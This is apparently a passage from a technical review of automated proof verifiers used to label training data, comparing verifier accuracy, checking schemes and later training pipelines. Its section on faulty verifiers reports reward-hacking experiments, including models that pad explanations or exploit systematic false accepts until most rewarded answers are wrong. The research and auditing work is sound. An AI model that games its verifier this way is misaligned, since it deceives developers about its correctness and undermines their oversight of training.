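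Mahdavi and colleagues report recall, which is the same as TPR, and precision, the share of accepted proofs that are correct. From these, one can work out what would happen with a set of the same composition that contained 100 correct proofs:

| Prompt | Correct proofs accepted | Flawed proofs accepted | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Proof Corpus | 99 | 115 | 46% |
| Strict grader | 45 | 3 | 94% |

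Both rows use the same model and the same proofs. With the first prompt, more than half of the proofs the verifier accepts are wrong. With the second, nearly all the proofs it accepts are correct, but it also rejects more than half of the correct proofs.

Which setting is better for training depends on how often the prover's attempts succeed. If one attempt in five is correct and the July 2026 rates apply, 42% of the proofs that GPT-5.5 accepts are correct. For Claude Opus 4.8, the figure is 28%, only 8 points above the 20% that comes from accepting every proof. On hard problems, where correct proofs are rare, even a modest rate of false accepts makes a large share of the accepted proofs wrong. False rejects do more harm on problems that the prover usually solves, because there are more correct proofs to penalize.

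Mahdavi and colleagues ran into the extreme case when they tried to reduce human grading. They had GPT-5 judge 48 proofs that GPT-OSS had written for two hard problems (5 and 6) from the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad. All 48 had critical errors, and GPT-5 accepted seven. Its TNR was a respectable 85%, but every proof it accepted was wrong. Neither a reference solution nor a majority vote over five judgements fixed the problem.

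Reference solutions have had uneven effects elsewhere too. On 429 contest proofs that experts had marked out of 7, a problem-specific marking scheme raised the precision of GPT-OSS-120B from 74% to 80% without lowering recall. On the 204 proofs from 2025, it made the results slightly worse. This gives some support to DeepSeek's reference-free approach, since the lack of a reference solution isn't the main obstacle, at least for this verifier.

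### What extra checking buys

Taking the majority verdict from repeated checks helps very little. Pandit and colleagues had a smaller OpenAI model, GPT-OSS-20B, judge the steps of each solution up to 16 times at its lowest reasoning effort, and the majority verdicts were no better than a single one. Letting the model reason for longer raised its balanced F1 on steps from 59.7 to 70.9, and raised GPT-OSS-120B's from 61.5 to 74.6.

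The unanimity rule does much better than majority voting. *Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026; first released November 2025) compared the two on 300 proofs sampled from a set of expert-marked olympiad solutions. Only solutions that scored 7 out of 7 counted as correct, and the verifiers saw no reference. Majority voting barely changed the results, while the unanimity rule kept improving them as the number of checks grew. This fits the theory above, since a majority vote ignores a flaw that only a few checks find.

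Repeating the same check is inefficient. The study's preferred method first checks the whole proof, then has the model concentrate on each half, then each quarter, always with the full proof as context. It stops as soon as a check finds a critical error. With three levels, a proof gets at most seven checks.

| Verifier | Method | Balanced F1 | Tokens per proof (weighted by price) | Cost per proof |
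|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | One check | 78 | 2,976 | $0.006 |
| GPT-5-mini | 12 checks of the whole proof | 87 | 35,676 | $0.071 |
| GPT-5-mini | Up to 7 checks at finer scales | 85 | 7,147 | $0.014 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | One check | 52 | 3,089 | $0.001 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 12 checks of the whole proof | 77 | 40,667 | $0.018 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Up to 7 checks at finer scales | 79 | 11,680 | $0.005 |

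On the full set of 1,000 solutions, the finer checks cut the share of flawed solutions that GPT-5-mini accepted from about 34% to 18%, but they also cut the share of correct solutions it accepted from 92% to 85%. For a company that labels millions of proofs, saving about four fifths of the tokens that 12 full readings use may matter more than the last two points of balanced F1.

Checking a proof in parts can also work poorly. Mahdavi and colleagues split proofs into individual steps and accepted a proof only if GPT-OSS-120B approved every step. Precision rose from 74% to 89%, but recall fell from 79% to 36%. A long proof has many steps, and a strict verifier is likely to reject at least one of them. The loss was milder in the other study, perhaps because its verifier was prompted to overlook easily fixed errors.

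Kong and colleagues applied the unanimity rule to a verifier they had trained themselves, with eight checks per proof. The share of flawed proofs it accepted fell from 23% to 15%, and the share of correct proofs it accepted fell from 81.4% to 79.4%. If the eight checks had been independent, with the same chance of acceptance for every proof in each group, only 19% of the correct proofs and practically none of the flawed ones would have passed all eight. The checks evidently usually gave the same verdict on a given proof, so requiring unanimity rejected few additional correct proofs but still let through 15% of the flawed ones.

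Another way to use extra computing is to have the model compare several judgements of a proof and choose the best one. Mahdavi and colleagues tried this after noticing, as Shao and colleagues had, that at least one of the judgements often identified the real mistake. For GPT-OSS-120B, precision on the 2025 proofs rose from 46% to 54%, while recall fell from 99% to 91%. The method is a rough form of meta-verification without the training, and the modest gain suggests that picking out the sound objection is itself hard for the model.

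Choosing the best of many proofs is easier than labelling each one, because the verifier only has to rank them. In the same study, judging each proof repeatedly and using the resulting scores improved the choice up to about 32 judgements per proof, after which performance levelled off. Comparing proofs directly in pairs worked about equally well, and which method did better depended on the model and the dataset. Averaging the scores of several models rarely beat the best single model.

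For very large searches, Mahdavi and colleagues combined the two methods. GPT-OSS-120B wrote 256 proofs, a knockout tournament of pairwise comparisons reduced them to 16, and the model then judged each remaining proof 32 times. This selection process takes roughly 750 calls, compared with 8,192 for judging every proof 32 times. At the model's usual output length, the 512 final judgements alone use nearly 9 million tokens. On one olympiad problem near the limit of the model's ability, the method selected a correct proof half the time, while the baseline without this search never did. One problem is too few to tell how general the gain is.

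### Errors in the human marks

All these scores take the human label as the truth. Huang and colleagues checked that assumption by rereading proofs that people had marked as correct and a verifier had rejected. They sorted the verifier's objections into critical errors that the graders had overlooked, minor matters of taste, and nonsense:

| Verifier | Critical error | Minor issue | Nonsense |
|---|---|---|---|
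| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 8 | 0 | 2 |
| GPT-5 | 9 | 9 | 2 |
| GPT-5-mini | 10 | 6 | 4 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 1 | 1 | 18 |

In at least 45% of the stronger verifiers' apparent false rejects, the verifier had found a real error. The sample is small, and the reviewers were testing their own method and could see the verifier's objection, so an independent panel might be harder to persuade. But the reviewers weren't simply agreeing with whatever a model wrote, since they dismissed nearly all of Qwen's objections as nonsense.

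The review covered only proofs on which graders and verifiers disagreed, so it could raise the verifiers' scores but not lower them. If graders missed serious errors that a verifier caught, they probably also missed some that the verifier missed. Every table above counts those proofs as correct acceptances.

It also casts some doubt on the 94 cases in which GPT-5.5 was supposedly too strict. However, Kong and colleagues' experts could read several model-written assessments of each proof while marking it, and were told not to trust them by default. This made the experts less likely to overlook an error that a model could find, though the assessments may also have influenced their judgment.

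### What training a verifier buys

Mahdavi and colleagues trained Qwen3-30B-A3B as a verifier by reinforcement learning on the Open Proof Corpus. The reward was 1 if the verdict matched the human label and 0 otherwise, however good or bad the verifier's reasons were. They then tested it on the 204 proofs from 2025 and on a second set designed to resist shortcuts. The second set has 19 hard contest problems with numerical answers and, for each problem, equal numbers of solutions with right and wrong final answers. A solution with a wrong final answer must be flawed, so accepting it is a mistake.

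Their precision and recall correspond roughly to the following acceptance rates. The second column of numbers is again scaled to a set with 100 correct proofs.

| Verifier | Correct proofs accepted | Flawed proofs accepted per 100 correct ones | Right-answer solutions accepted | Wrong-answer solutions accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, Open Proof Corpus prompt | 100% | 337 | 67% | 44% |
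| Trained, same prompt | 95% | 80 | 17% | 10% |
| Untrained, strict-grader prompt | 87% | 64 | 16% | 8% |

Training appears very successful on the proofs, where it removed three quarters of the false accepts and made the verifier reject hardly any more correct proofs. On the solutions with numerical answers, it only made the verifier less likely to accept any solution, right or wrong. The share of accepted solutions with the right answer rose from 60% to 63%, which is within the noise, and accepting at random would give 50%.

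Mahdavi and colleagues conclude that training mostly taught the verifier to recognize a bad style of proof, such as one with missing justifications, and to set a stricter threshold. The bottom row supports this conclusion, since a stricter prompt had about the same effect without any training. Alternatively, many solutions with right answers may have had gaps and deserved rejection, as Guo and colleagues found for earlier models. That could explain the drop from 67% to 17%, but not why the verifier remained so poor at telling right answers from wrong ones.

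The training set had only about 3,000 proofs with noisy labels, so the result doesn't rule out that better training teaches more mathematics. Kong and colleagues offer some evidence that it can. They started from Intern-S2-Preview-35B, collected about 2,000 expert annotations, and tested each stage of training on 94 held-out proofs:

| Stage | Correct proofs accepted | Flawed proofs accepted | Balanced F1, verdicts only |
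|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 76.1% | 48.4% | 61.5 |
| Reward for the verdict alone | 65.5% | 32.7% | 66.4 |
| Reward for verdict and reasons | 66.1% | 27.9% | 69.0 |
| More expert-labelled hard proofs | 56.8% | 20.2% | 66.4 |
| Added correct proofs | 81.4% | 23.0% | 79.1 |
| Eight checks, unanimity rule | 79.4% | 15.0% | 82.1 |

Rewarding the reasons also improved the verdicts, as one would expect from DeepSeek's use of meta-verification. But the effect is small, because the drop from 32.7% to 27.9% amounts to at most four or five of the 94 proofs. The judge that scored the reasons during training had the experts' notes, as in the benchmark.

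The largest single gain came from a form of automatic labelling. Most of the hard proofs that experts had annotated were flawed, and training on them made the verifier reject too many proofs. Kong and colleagues therefore had models repair flawed proofs by following the experts' suggestions. DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GPT-5.5 checked the repaired proofs, and about 1,200 that passed went into the training data as correct. Balanced F1 rose from 66.4 to 79.1. No person appears to have audited these labels, but the improvement was measured against human marks, so enough of the labels must have been right to be useful. DeepSeek's procedure gets no such help from experts in its last rounds, and it also has to label proofs that nobody has repaired.

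On the same 94 proofs, GPT-5.5 scored 70.6 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro 69.9, well below the specialist's 82.1. The comparison may favour the specialist. Kong and colleagues' pipeline reads a reference solution, but they don't say whether the two general models received one. The specialist had also trained on other proofs of the benchmark's problems, so it may have already seen the problems in the test, though not the held-out proofs.

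### Older proofs and newer provers

A fixed test set contains only the mistakes of the provers used to build it. The solutions in Hard2Verify come from three 2025 models, and how well verifiers did depended on which model wrote the solution. They caught Claude Sonnet 4's errors most easily. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, used as verifiers, both had their lowest true negative rate (TNR) on Gemini 2.5 Pro's solutions, so Gemini was worse at finding errors in its own work than in the other models' work. A verifier's score on older proofs therefore probably overstates how well it will do on proofs from a stronger prover, especially one that shares its training.

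The benchmark from July 2026 uses newer models and harder mathematics, but it has a different gap because of how Kong and colleagues selected its proofs. They ran Intern-S2-Preview-35B on each candidate proof several times and kept only those on which its verdicts varied. This removed easy cases, but it also removed any flawed proof that the model accepted every time. Their verifier was developed from the same model, so its 15% rate of false accepts comes from a test that excluded many of the flawed proofs it was most likely to accept.

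Unlike DeepSeek's prover, none of these provers had trained against the verifier being tested. To measure how accurate the labels are for a prover that had, experts would have to grade a new random sample of its proofs in every round, including proofs that passed every check.

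## Controlled experiments with faulty and outdated verifiers

Experts would be slow to grade new proofs in every round, but on simpler tasks a program can compute the true score. Researchers can then train a model against a verifier they know to be faulty and measure correctness separately from reward.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), by Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton, reports an early experiment of this kind. A reward model predicts how highly people would rate a response. Gao and his co-authors used one reward model, the "gold" standard, in place of human judgement, and optimized responses for the score of a different, fixed reward model. With enough optimization, the gold score fell while the other score kept rising. This is called reward overoptimization. Reward hacking is a related term for any case in which a model earns more reward while getting worse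 at the intended task.

### A true score for reasons

Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, built a task in which the reward depends on a model's reasons as well as its verdict. The model has to explain why an access policy allows or blocks an action. The policy uses ten features, such as the tool and the user's role, which can combine in 124,416 ways. That is few enough for a program to find every minimal sufficient reason, meaning a set of features that determines the decision but would no longer do so if any feature were removed.

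The exact reward is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, with deductions for excess length and for stating the wrong decision. Precision is the share of cited features that belong to some minimal reason. Recall is the share of the best-matching minimal reason that the explanation cites. Suppose three features settle a decision and no others matter. An explanation that cites only those three scores 1. One that cites eight features, including the three, has a precision of 3/8 and a recall of 1, and their harmonic mean is 0.55.

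The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter model for 150 steps against each of several faulty verifiers, while the exact verifier scored every response in the background. The model's true score on unfamiliar policies started at 0.731. Where the table gives two scores, they come from two runs.

| Verifier used as the reward | True score after training |
|---|---|
| Exact | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Ignores irrelevant features (checks only that the cited ones settle the decision) | 0.667, 0.639 |
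| Measures recall without precision | 0.692 |
| Checks only the verdict, "allow" or "block" | 0.714 |
| Misreads each feature at random 5% of the time | 0.821 |
| Misreads each feature at random 15% of the time | 0.678, 0.648 |
| Misreads each feature at random 30% of the time | 0.641 |
| Lacks one of the policy's rules | 0.875, 0.840 |
| Confuses related features | 0.844, 0.806 |
| Has a language model identify the cited features | 0.865 |

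When the verifier ignored irrelevant features, the model learned to pad its explanations with them. In the first run, that verifier gave the trained model 0.940 on the test policies, while the model's true score was 0.667. With the verifier that checked only the verdict, the model learned nothing in 137 of the 150 steps, because nearly every response already had the right verdict and the rewards in a group were usually all equal.

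The verifier that lacked a rule did no measurable harm. It scored explanations too low but mostly ranked them correctly, and training compared each response only with others in its group. Arunkumar and colleagues call this verifier "stale", but an outdated proof verifier would probably make the opposite error. If it learned from an earlier prover's mistakes, it is likely to pass subtler ones and so score proofs too high.

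Verifiers that overrate explanations seem to do more harm than those that underrate them. For the same amount of misranking that reached the model, they did about 2.3 times as much damage. In total, however, the 30% noise did as much harm as the verifier that rewarded padding. The size of the effect is also uncertain. In ten repeats with different software, models and settings, rewarding padding lowered the true score by 0.017 to 0.096, compared with 0.218 in the original experiment. Arunkumar and colleagues tested several possible causes of the difference, but none accounted for it.

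### When accepted errors take over

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, work out when reward can rise while correctness falls. Let p be the share of responses that a fixed verifier accepts, and q the share of those that are wrong. They assume that the verifier never rejects a correct response, so the share of correct responses is p(1 − q). This falls whenever

p · (rate of increase of q) > (1 − q) · (rate of increase of p).

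If the acceptance rate rises from 60% to 90% while the share of accepted responses that are wrong rises from 10% to 50%, the share of all responses that are both accepted and correct falls from 54% to 45%.

Their theory also gives a condition for q to grow:

(h − g) · (g − n) + q‖h − g‖² > 0.

Here h, g and n are the directions in parameter space that most increase the log-probability of accepted errors, correct responses and rejected responses, respectively. The first term is positive when changes that favour correct responses over rejected ones also favour accepted errors over correct responses. For proofs, learning to write in a confident and complete style might have that effect. The second term is never negative. It grows with q because accepted errors receive more of the reward as the model produces more of them.

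The result therefore depends on the share of accepted responses that are wrong at the start. In simulations with a simple model, correctness rose throughout when that share was 10%, rose and then fell when it was 30%, and fell from the beginning when it was 50%.

Moya and colleagues then trained a small language model, Qwen2-0.5B, to replace digits according to given rules. The verifier checked only part of the answer, and each prompt contained a hint that made it easy to get that part right and the rest wrong. Before reinforcement learning, they fine-tuned the model on a mixture of 30% correct responses, 30% incorrect responses that the verifier accepted, and 40% responses that it rejected. After 20 rounds of GRPO, the verifier accepted 99.4% of the responses, but only 2.2% were correct.

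Audits reversed this result. An audit reveals whether an accepted response is really correct. The researchers adjusted each update to make the audited errors less likely, after removing any part of the adjustment that would slow the rise in acceptance. With audits of every accepted response, 97.2% of responses were correct, compared with 95.2% with audits of one in four. Proofs would probably be harder to correct this way, because this task had one obvious way to cheat and the audits were never wrong.

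A monitor needs some outside information of this sort. Two training runs could have the same problems, responses and verdicts but differ in whether some of the accepted responses are correct. Training would go the same way in both, so a monitor that uses only the training record couldn't tell them apart. DeepSeek's meta-verifier uses outside information from expert ratings, but only about flaws that an analysis reports.

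### Errors that nobody planted

Moya and colleagues designed their verifier to be easy to exploit. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) studied errors in a test suite that developers use to train models. MBPP, a collection of short Python exercises, has about three tests per exercise, and some wrong programs pass them all. An extended version has about 105 per exercise.

Zhang trained two versions of a 1.5-billion-parameter model on the same 250 exercises, with five runs of 400 steps each. One version got its reward from the original tests and the other from the extra tests. Before the main runs, Zhang committed to accepting any loss of less than 1.5 percentage points on unseen exercises.

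Training reward was 8.37 points higher with the original tests than with the extra tests. On unseen exercises, however, the model trained on the extra tests scored only 0.20 points higher (upper confidence bound 0.75). Both models improved. The share of rewarded programs that failed the extra tests didn't grow measurably, even in a longer run of 800 steps.

Some of the extra tests were themselves faulty, so not all of those programs were wrong. Zhang reviewed all 2,821 cases and confirmed real errors in about 48%. The untrained model already produced most of the same kinds of wrong output, which suggests that training rewarded existing mistakes without teaching the model to seek out weak tests.

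The results probably differ from those of the digit task because of how well a single trick carries over to other problems. In the digit task, copying the hint worked on every prompt, so each success made the next one more likely. The wrong programs were much more varied. The 55 confirmed errors in the largest recurring group all came from different programs. Wrong programs also often appeared in the same group as correct ones and earned the same reward, so training did not favor them. But in about 12% of the groups with any accepted program, every accepted program failed the extra tests, so training reinforced only programs that failed.

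An audit that sampled 16 programs per exercise before training found most of the problems. On exercises where it found weak tests, 45.9% of the rewarded programs later failed the extra tests, compared with 2.1% on the others.

### Why false accepts and false rejects do different damage

If a verifier never accepts a wrong response, the share of correct responses is at least as high as the share it accepts. Training can then raise the reward to 90% only if at least 90% of responses are correct. If a verifier never rejects a correct response, the share it accepts is only an upper limit on the share that are correct, which is how it could accept 99.4% of responses when only 2.2% were correct.

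False rejects still penalize good work and slow learning. When a verifier rejects every correct attempt at a problem, the model gets no credit for solving it. Gupta and Joshi describe a verifier without reference answers that rejected 49% of correct responses to the hardest quarter of problems, but only 0.6% of those to the easiest quarter. Errors like these would remove reward from the problems where a prover has the most to learn.

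When errors are random, false accepts and false rejects are closer in their effects. Gupta and Joshi report a coding experiment by Rad and colleagues in which the useful signal, t − f, was 0.3 whether most errors were false rejects or false accepts. The final score was 16.0 with mostly false rejects, 14.6 with mostly false accepts, and 20.8 without errors. Arunkumar and colleagues cite an experiment on grade-school problems in which random false rejects did more damage, possibly because models already solve most of those problems.

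Systematic false accepts are worse because a model can learn to trigger them. In arithmetic experiments by Egashira and colleagues, also described in the survey, the verifier wrongly accepted any response with a certain superficial feature. One such feature cut accuracy from 85.6% to 0.6%, and another held it at 64.3%. When the verifier rewarded the feature only half the time, the model did not exploit it. The damage depended on how much extra reward the feature brought and how often the model initially produced it.

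Models can often avoid systematic false rejects by writing correct answers in a form the checker accepts, but training does not similarly push them to change wrong answers that the checker systematically accepts.

### When a noisy verifier was good enough

Some models learn well from very unreliable rewards if the errors are random. Gupta and Joshi report that Lv and colleagues reversed the rewards for 40% of the questions in training. Qwen2.5-7B still improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on a test of competition problems, compared with 75.9% when all the rewards were right. Reversing 40% leaves t at 0.6 and f at 0.4, so the signal was a fifth of its normal strength but still favored correct answers on average.

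Incorrect rewards did more harm in other experiments. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when Lv and colleagues reversed 30% of its rewards. In code experiments by Plesner and colleagues, reversing every reward in up to 15% of groups lowered scores by less than 2 points, while reversing 10% of individual rewards lowered them by 3 to 4.7 points.

Results with Qwen models also need some caution. In another experiment in the survey, a related model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, gained 21.4 points on the same test after training with completely random rewards, and researchers disagree about why. If a model can improve that much without information about correctness, its improvement under a noisy verifier is weak evidence that the verifier was good enough.

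Mistakes in automatic proof labels are unlikely to be random, since they come from the model's own misjudgements. In a closer comparison from the survey, researchers replaced correct reference answers with wrong answers that the model itself had given. Average accuracy on five mathematics tests fell by 1.5 points when they replaced 10% of the answers and by 9.8 points when they replaced them all. Accuracy declined steadily rather than collapsing, but the wrong answers were specific to each question and offered no general trick to learn.

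### Training the verifier on current work

DeepSeek's cycle also assumes that a verifier benefits from training on the prover's latest work. The most direct test of this is in code. In *V1*, Singh, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model to write programs and to compare pairs of its own programs, rating each from 1 to 10. They ran the programs on tests to get the true labels.

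One version of the model learned to verify using programs it had just written, while the other used eight programs per problem that the original model had written before training. Both versions also trained on writing programs, and both used the same number of comparisons to choose among final solutions. Training on current programs gave better results on all three code benchmarks. Since both versions had reliable labels, the result supports training on the model's current work, but the experiment did not test labels that the model produced itself.

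The full method also beat ordinary reinforcement learning by 2.9, 2.7 and 8.7 points on the three benchmarks when the model made a single attempt. Those gains show the value of learning to verify and write together, but don't isolate the effect of using current programs.

Training one model to both write and verify programs created new ways for it to earn reward without improving. If the verifier could learn from pairs of wrong programs, the model could write obviously bad programs and earn reward for recognizing them. Singh and colleagues prevented this by using only pairs with at least one correct program. DeepSeek limits a similar incentive by giving its prover less reward for a failed proof that it correctly identifies as wrong than for a successful one.

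Pan, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *CoVerRL*, dropped the true labels as well. Their problems have definite final answers, and one model both solves and verifies:

1. The model writes 32 solutions, and the most common answer becomes the provisional label.
2. It checks up to eight solutions with that answer, and the problem stays in the training data only if most of them pass.
3. The verifier learns to accept solutions with the most common answer and to reject one with the least common answer, using equal numbers of each.
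4. The solver learns to give the most common answer and to correct solutions that the verifier rejects.

Majority voting without a verifier gets worse over time, because it rewards the model's most common answer even when that answer is wrong. For a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the share of correct rewards fell from about 95% to 80% without the verifier but stayed above 90% with it. The share of correct labels rose from 75% to 88% with the verifier. The model's accuracy in judging its own solutions to competition problems rose from 55.8% to 81.2%.

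Those averages don't show the verifier's high rate of false accepts. The share of wrong solutions it caught rose from about 22% to nearly 50%, so it still accepted about half of them at the end. It wrongly rejected only about 5% of correct solutions.

Pan and colleagues also tried leaving out parts of the method. These are average scores for the same Qwen model on three mathematics tests and one science test:

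| Training | First attempt | After checking and revising |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.4% | 27.1% |
| Majority vote alone | 33.1% | 33.0% |
| Full method, but without training the verifier | 33.4% | 33.5% |
| Full method, but without using the verifier to filter problems | 34.6% | 36.8% |
| Full method | 36.9% | 38.7% |

Without training, the verifier added almost nothing to majority voting. This result doesn't show what happens when a good verifier goes out of date, because the untrained verifier was poor from the start. The comparison by Singh and colleagues is better evidence of that, since both of their versions had learned to verify.

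The training data needed a balance of right and wrong examples. When Pan and colleagues combined majority voting with an existing method that didn't balance them, the verifier learned to reject nearly everything, and the solver's accuracy collapsed. Kong and colleagues' proof verifier had a milder form of this problem when most of its new training proofs were flawed.

### From code and short answers to proofs

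The finding about the type of error probably carries over best to proof verifiers. A verifier's blind spots won't average out the way random errors do, and the harm from each should depend on whether the prover can exploit it on many problems. An unusual slip in one geometry proof is like one of Zhang's wrong programs. Citing theorems without checking their conditions could work on almost any problem, like copying the hint in the digit task, and the prover's reward already favours not disclosing flaws that the verifier misses.

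Extrapolating to larger models is harder. The language models in the access-policy, digit, Python, V1 and CoVerRL experiments all had between 0.5 and 7 billion parameters. In one of the repeats by Arunkumar and colleagues, giving a model more preliminary training raised its starting score from 0.672 to 0.764, and the damage from rewarding padding rose from a negligible 0.017 to 0.087. A more capable prover may likewise find weaknesses in a verifier that a small model can't. Zhang's reassuring result therefore may not hold for a system like DeepSeekMath-V2, which also trained on much harder problems.

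Proofs are also much longer than these tasks, so errors in them are easier to miss. Zhang cites work on coding agents in which the verification gap (in that work, the shortfall in checking) widened by 28 percentage points for every tenfold increase in code size. These experiments include no similar measurement for proofs of increasing length.

CoVerRL makes labels by counting how many solutions reach the same answer. This doesn't carry over directly to proofs, because all attempts at a proof end with the same conclusion. DeepSeek has to rely on the verifier's own judgement where CoVerRL can use a vote.

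Audits could also be used outside controlled experiments, but they would take a lot of expert time. Suppose the verifier accepts 200 of the 800 proofs in a small training round, and experts audit a random quarter of those. At Pandit and colleagues' rate of two and a half hours per solution, the audit would take 125 hours, compared with 2,000 for marking all 800.

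## Later training runs and the official marking at IMO 2026

After DeepSeekMath-V2 was released, developers could skip its labelling procedure and get training examples from a finished DeepSeek model instead. NVIDIA did this for two systems and entered the second in the 2026 IMO, where official graders marked its proofs.

### DeepSeek's next two models

DeepSeek itself was the first to reuse the method. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (Liu, Mei and colleagues at DeepSeek, 2025) describes a general-purpose model from December 2025 and an experimental variant, V3.2-Speciale. DeepSeek trained Speciale only on reasoning tasks, with a weaker penalty for long responses, and added DeepSeekMath-V2's dataset and reward method to improve the variant's proofs.

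The paper describes this reuse in one sentence, which doesn't specify whether the dataset contained the contest problems, the labelled proofs, or both. It is also unclear whether the team labelled new proofs as Speciale improved or relied on a verifier trained on an earlier prover's work.

Speciale used DeepSeekMath-V2's cycle of proving, checking and revising, and scored the same 35 points out of 42 on the IMO 2025 problems. On the 2025 China Mathematical Olympiad it scored 102 out of 126, with full marks on only one of the six problems. The description of the evaluation doesn't identify who marked the proofs. The paper also gives no proof scores for a version of Speciale trained without the borrowed data and reward, so these results can't show what the automatic labels contributed.

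*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a more general form of the idea. For tasks that a program can't easily check, the model being trained also judges the answers. DeepSeek trains this judging by reinforcement learning, using scoring guidelines and what it calls a minimal set of human annotations. DeepSeekMath-V2 similarly used one model to both write and verify proofs, but the account of V4's training doesn't mention the earlier model's proof data or reward.

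V4 uses self-verification in its most compute-intensive search for formal proofs. The model writes solutions in ordinary language, discards those that fail its own checks, and passes the rest to an agent that tries to prove the statement in Lean. If the model accepts a wrong solution, the agent may waste computation on it, but Lean will still reject any wrong proof.

### Learning from a finished verifier

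*Nemotron-Cascade 2*, from March 2026, is a much smaller model than Speciale, with 30 billion parameters, of which it uses 3 billion for each token. For its first stage of training on proofs, NVIDIA had Speciale write about 410,000 proofs and 400,000 verifications for 98,000 problems from Art of Problem Solving. Nemotron-Cascade 2 then learned to imitate them, a method called distillation.

Distillation is simpler than DeepSeek's cycle because the teacher model already exists. But a student model that imitates 400,000 of the teacher's verdicts also learns to overlook the same kinds of errors the teacher does, because imitation alone provides no signal that a verdict is wrong.

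With DeepSeek's search method, the model solved five of the six IMO 2025 problems. One of the paper's authors, a gold medallist at the 2015 IMO, marked all the solutions except the one to problem 2. That solution relied on a long coordinate calculation, which NVIDIA thought would be hard for a person to verify line by line. A language model marked it instead, using a reference solution and a marking scheme, and awarded it 7 of the 35 points.

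### An automatic mark that was too generous

NVIDIA also needed an automatic grader for IMO-ProofBench, so it tested Speciale on proofs by DeepSeekMath-V2 that people had already marked. Speciale graded each proof 64 times. On the advanced half, its grades averaged 73.8%, or about 155 of the 210 points. DeepSeek's experts had given DeepSeekMath-V2 61.9%, or 130 points.

NVIDIA then changed how it combined the grades. If any of the 64 attempts graded a proof 0, the proof got 0. Otherwise, it got the average grade. This lowered DeepSeekMath-V2's score to 57.7%, or about 121 points, much closer to the human total.

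An average can hide a serious error that is caught in only some of the gradings. Suppose 48 gradings give a proof 7 points and the other 16 give it 0 because of a fatal error. The average is 5.25, which looks like the score of a nearly complete solution. Under the stricter rule the proof gets 0, and a human marker who saw the error would probably give it 0 too.

One mistaken zero can make a good proof fail, much as one invented flaw among 64 analyses can. This can't have happened often on the easier problems, because DeepSeekMath-V2 scored 99.5% on the basic half with the same grader.

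The close match to the human total is still weak evidence for the new rule, because NVIDIA chose the rule after comparing scores on these same proofs, and two totals can agree even when the marks for individual proofs don't. Nemotron-Cascade 2's own 53.4% on the advanced half is harder to interpret because Speciale graded the proofs. Nemotron-Cascade 2 had learned to imitate Speciale's proofs and verdicts, so the two models may miss the same flaws.

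### A marking scheme for every problem

In *QED-Nano*, Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) describe a prover with only 4 billion parameters. They considered DeepSeek's training difficult to reproduce because its data and reward functions weren't available and it needed human judgement at several stages. They therefore kept DeepSeekMath-V2 as a teacher but replaced its verifier with a different source of rewards.

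The small model first trained on 7,500 proofs that DeepSeekMath-V2 had written for about 4,300 problems. Incorrect proofs were kept because even those might teach the model something about how to write a proof. Rewards for correct mathematics came in the next stage.

For that stage, Gemini 3 Pro wrote a 7-point marking scheme for each problem. Each scheme listed the steps that earn points, the claims that earn none, and the mistakes that lose points. A small OpenAI model, GPT-OSS-20B, then marked each attempt against the scheme, and the mark became the reward.

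An invented scheme for the claim about primes might give these points:

- **2 points** for showing that 3 divides p² − 1
- **4 points** for showing that 8 divides p² − 1
- **1 point** for combining the two results, because 3 and 8 have no common factor

The flawed proof that multiplies 4 by 6 gets 2 points. The scheme gives the grader a short list of things to look for, so it doesn't need to search the whole proof for errors. It can mark this proof by checking that it never shows that 8 divides p² − 1, without identifying the underlying mistake, which is that the product of two divisors of a number may not divide that number.

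The marking schemes probably explain how such a small model could do the grading. Qu and colleagues found that GPT-OSS-20B marked nearly as well as GPT-OSS-120B when both had the schemes. Without a scheme, GPT-OSS-120B accepted 61% of the flawed proofs in the test by Kong and colleagues, although those proofs concerned more advanced mathematics.

Marking schemes also give more informative rewards. On DeepSeek's scale, a proof that is missing one essential step and a page of nonsense can both get 0. A marking scheme might give the first 5 points and the second 0, so GRPO can reinforce the better attempt even when no attempt in the group is complete.

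Labelling is still difficult, though, because someone has to know how to solve a problem before they can list the steps of a solution. Olympiad archives include solutions, but a reference-free verifier would be most useful for unsolved problems, which have none. A model could write a marking scheme from its own solution, but someone would then have to check that solution.

A marking scheme can also be wrong, or fit only one method of proof. The proof that writes p as 6q ± 1 never treats 3 and 8 separately, so a grader that follows the scheme literally would give it too few points. An error in a scheme affects the grading of every attempt at the problem. Qu and colleagues found substantial logical gaps in some of the reference proofs from their forum data and used another model to filter out bad entries.

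The finished model was tested with and without a search in which it repeatedly summarized its progress and continued from the summary. The search could use up to 2 million tokens per problem.

| Test | QED-Nano without search | QED-Nano with search |
|---|---|---|
| IMO-ProofBench | 40% | 57% |
| ProofBench, another set of proof problems | 45% | 63% |
| IMO-AnswerBench, problems with final answers | 68% | 77% |

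The first score is far above what other models of its size achieve, and the search raises it close to Gemini 3 Pro's on IMO-ProofBench. So a developer can train a good olympiad prover without DeepSeek's labelling cycle, provided that stronger models can write the first proofs and the marking schemes. The scores aren't directly comparable with those of Nemotron-Cascade 2, because different models graded the proofs.

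Textbooks are another source of proofs that need no verifier's label. For *Scaling Mathematical Proof Supervision from Structured Textbooks*, Fang, Hua and colleagues (2026) extracted about 206,000 training examples from the printed proofs in 2,118 textbooks and had models write another 174,000 that fill gaps in those proofs. Training on nearly all of this material raised a 30-billion-parameter model's score from 13% to 44% on exercises from unseen textbooks. But textbooks seldom contain the kinds of mistakes a prover makes, so they are of limited use for teaching a verifier to find such mistakes.

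### How NVIDIA trained its IMO 2026 system

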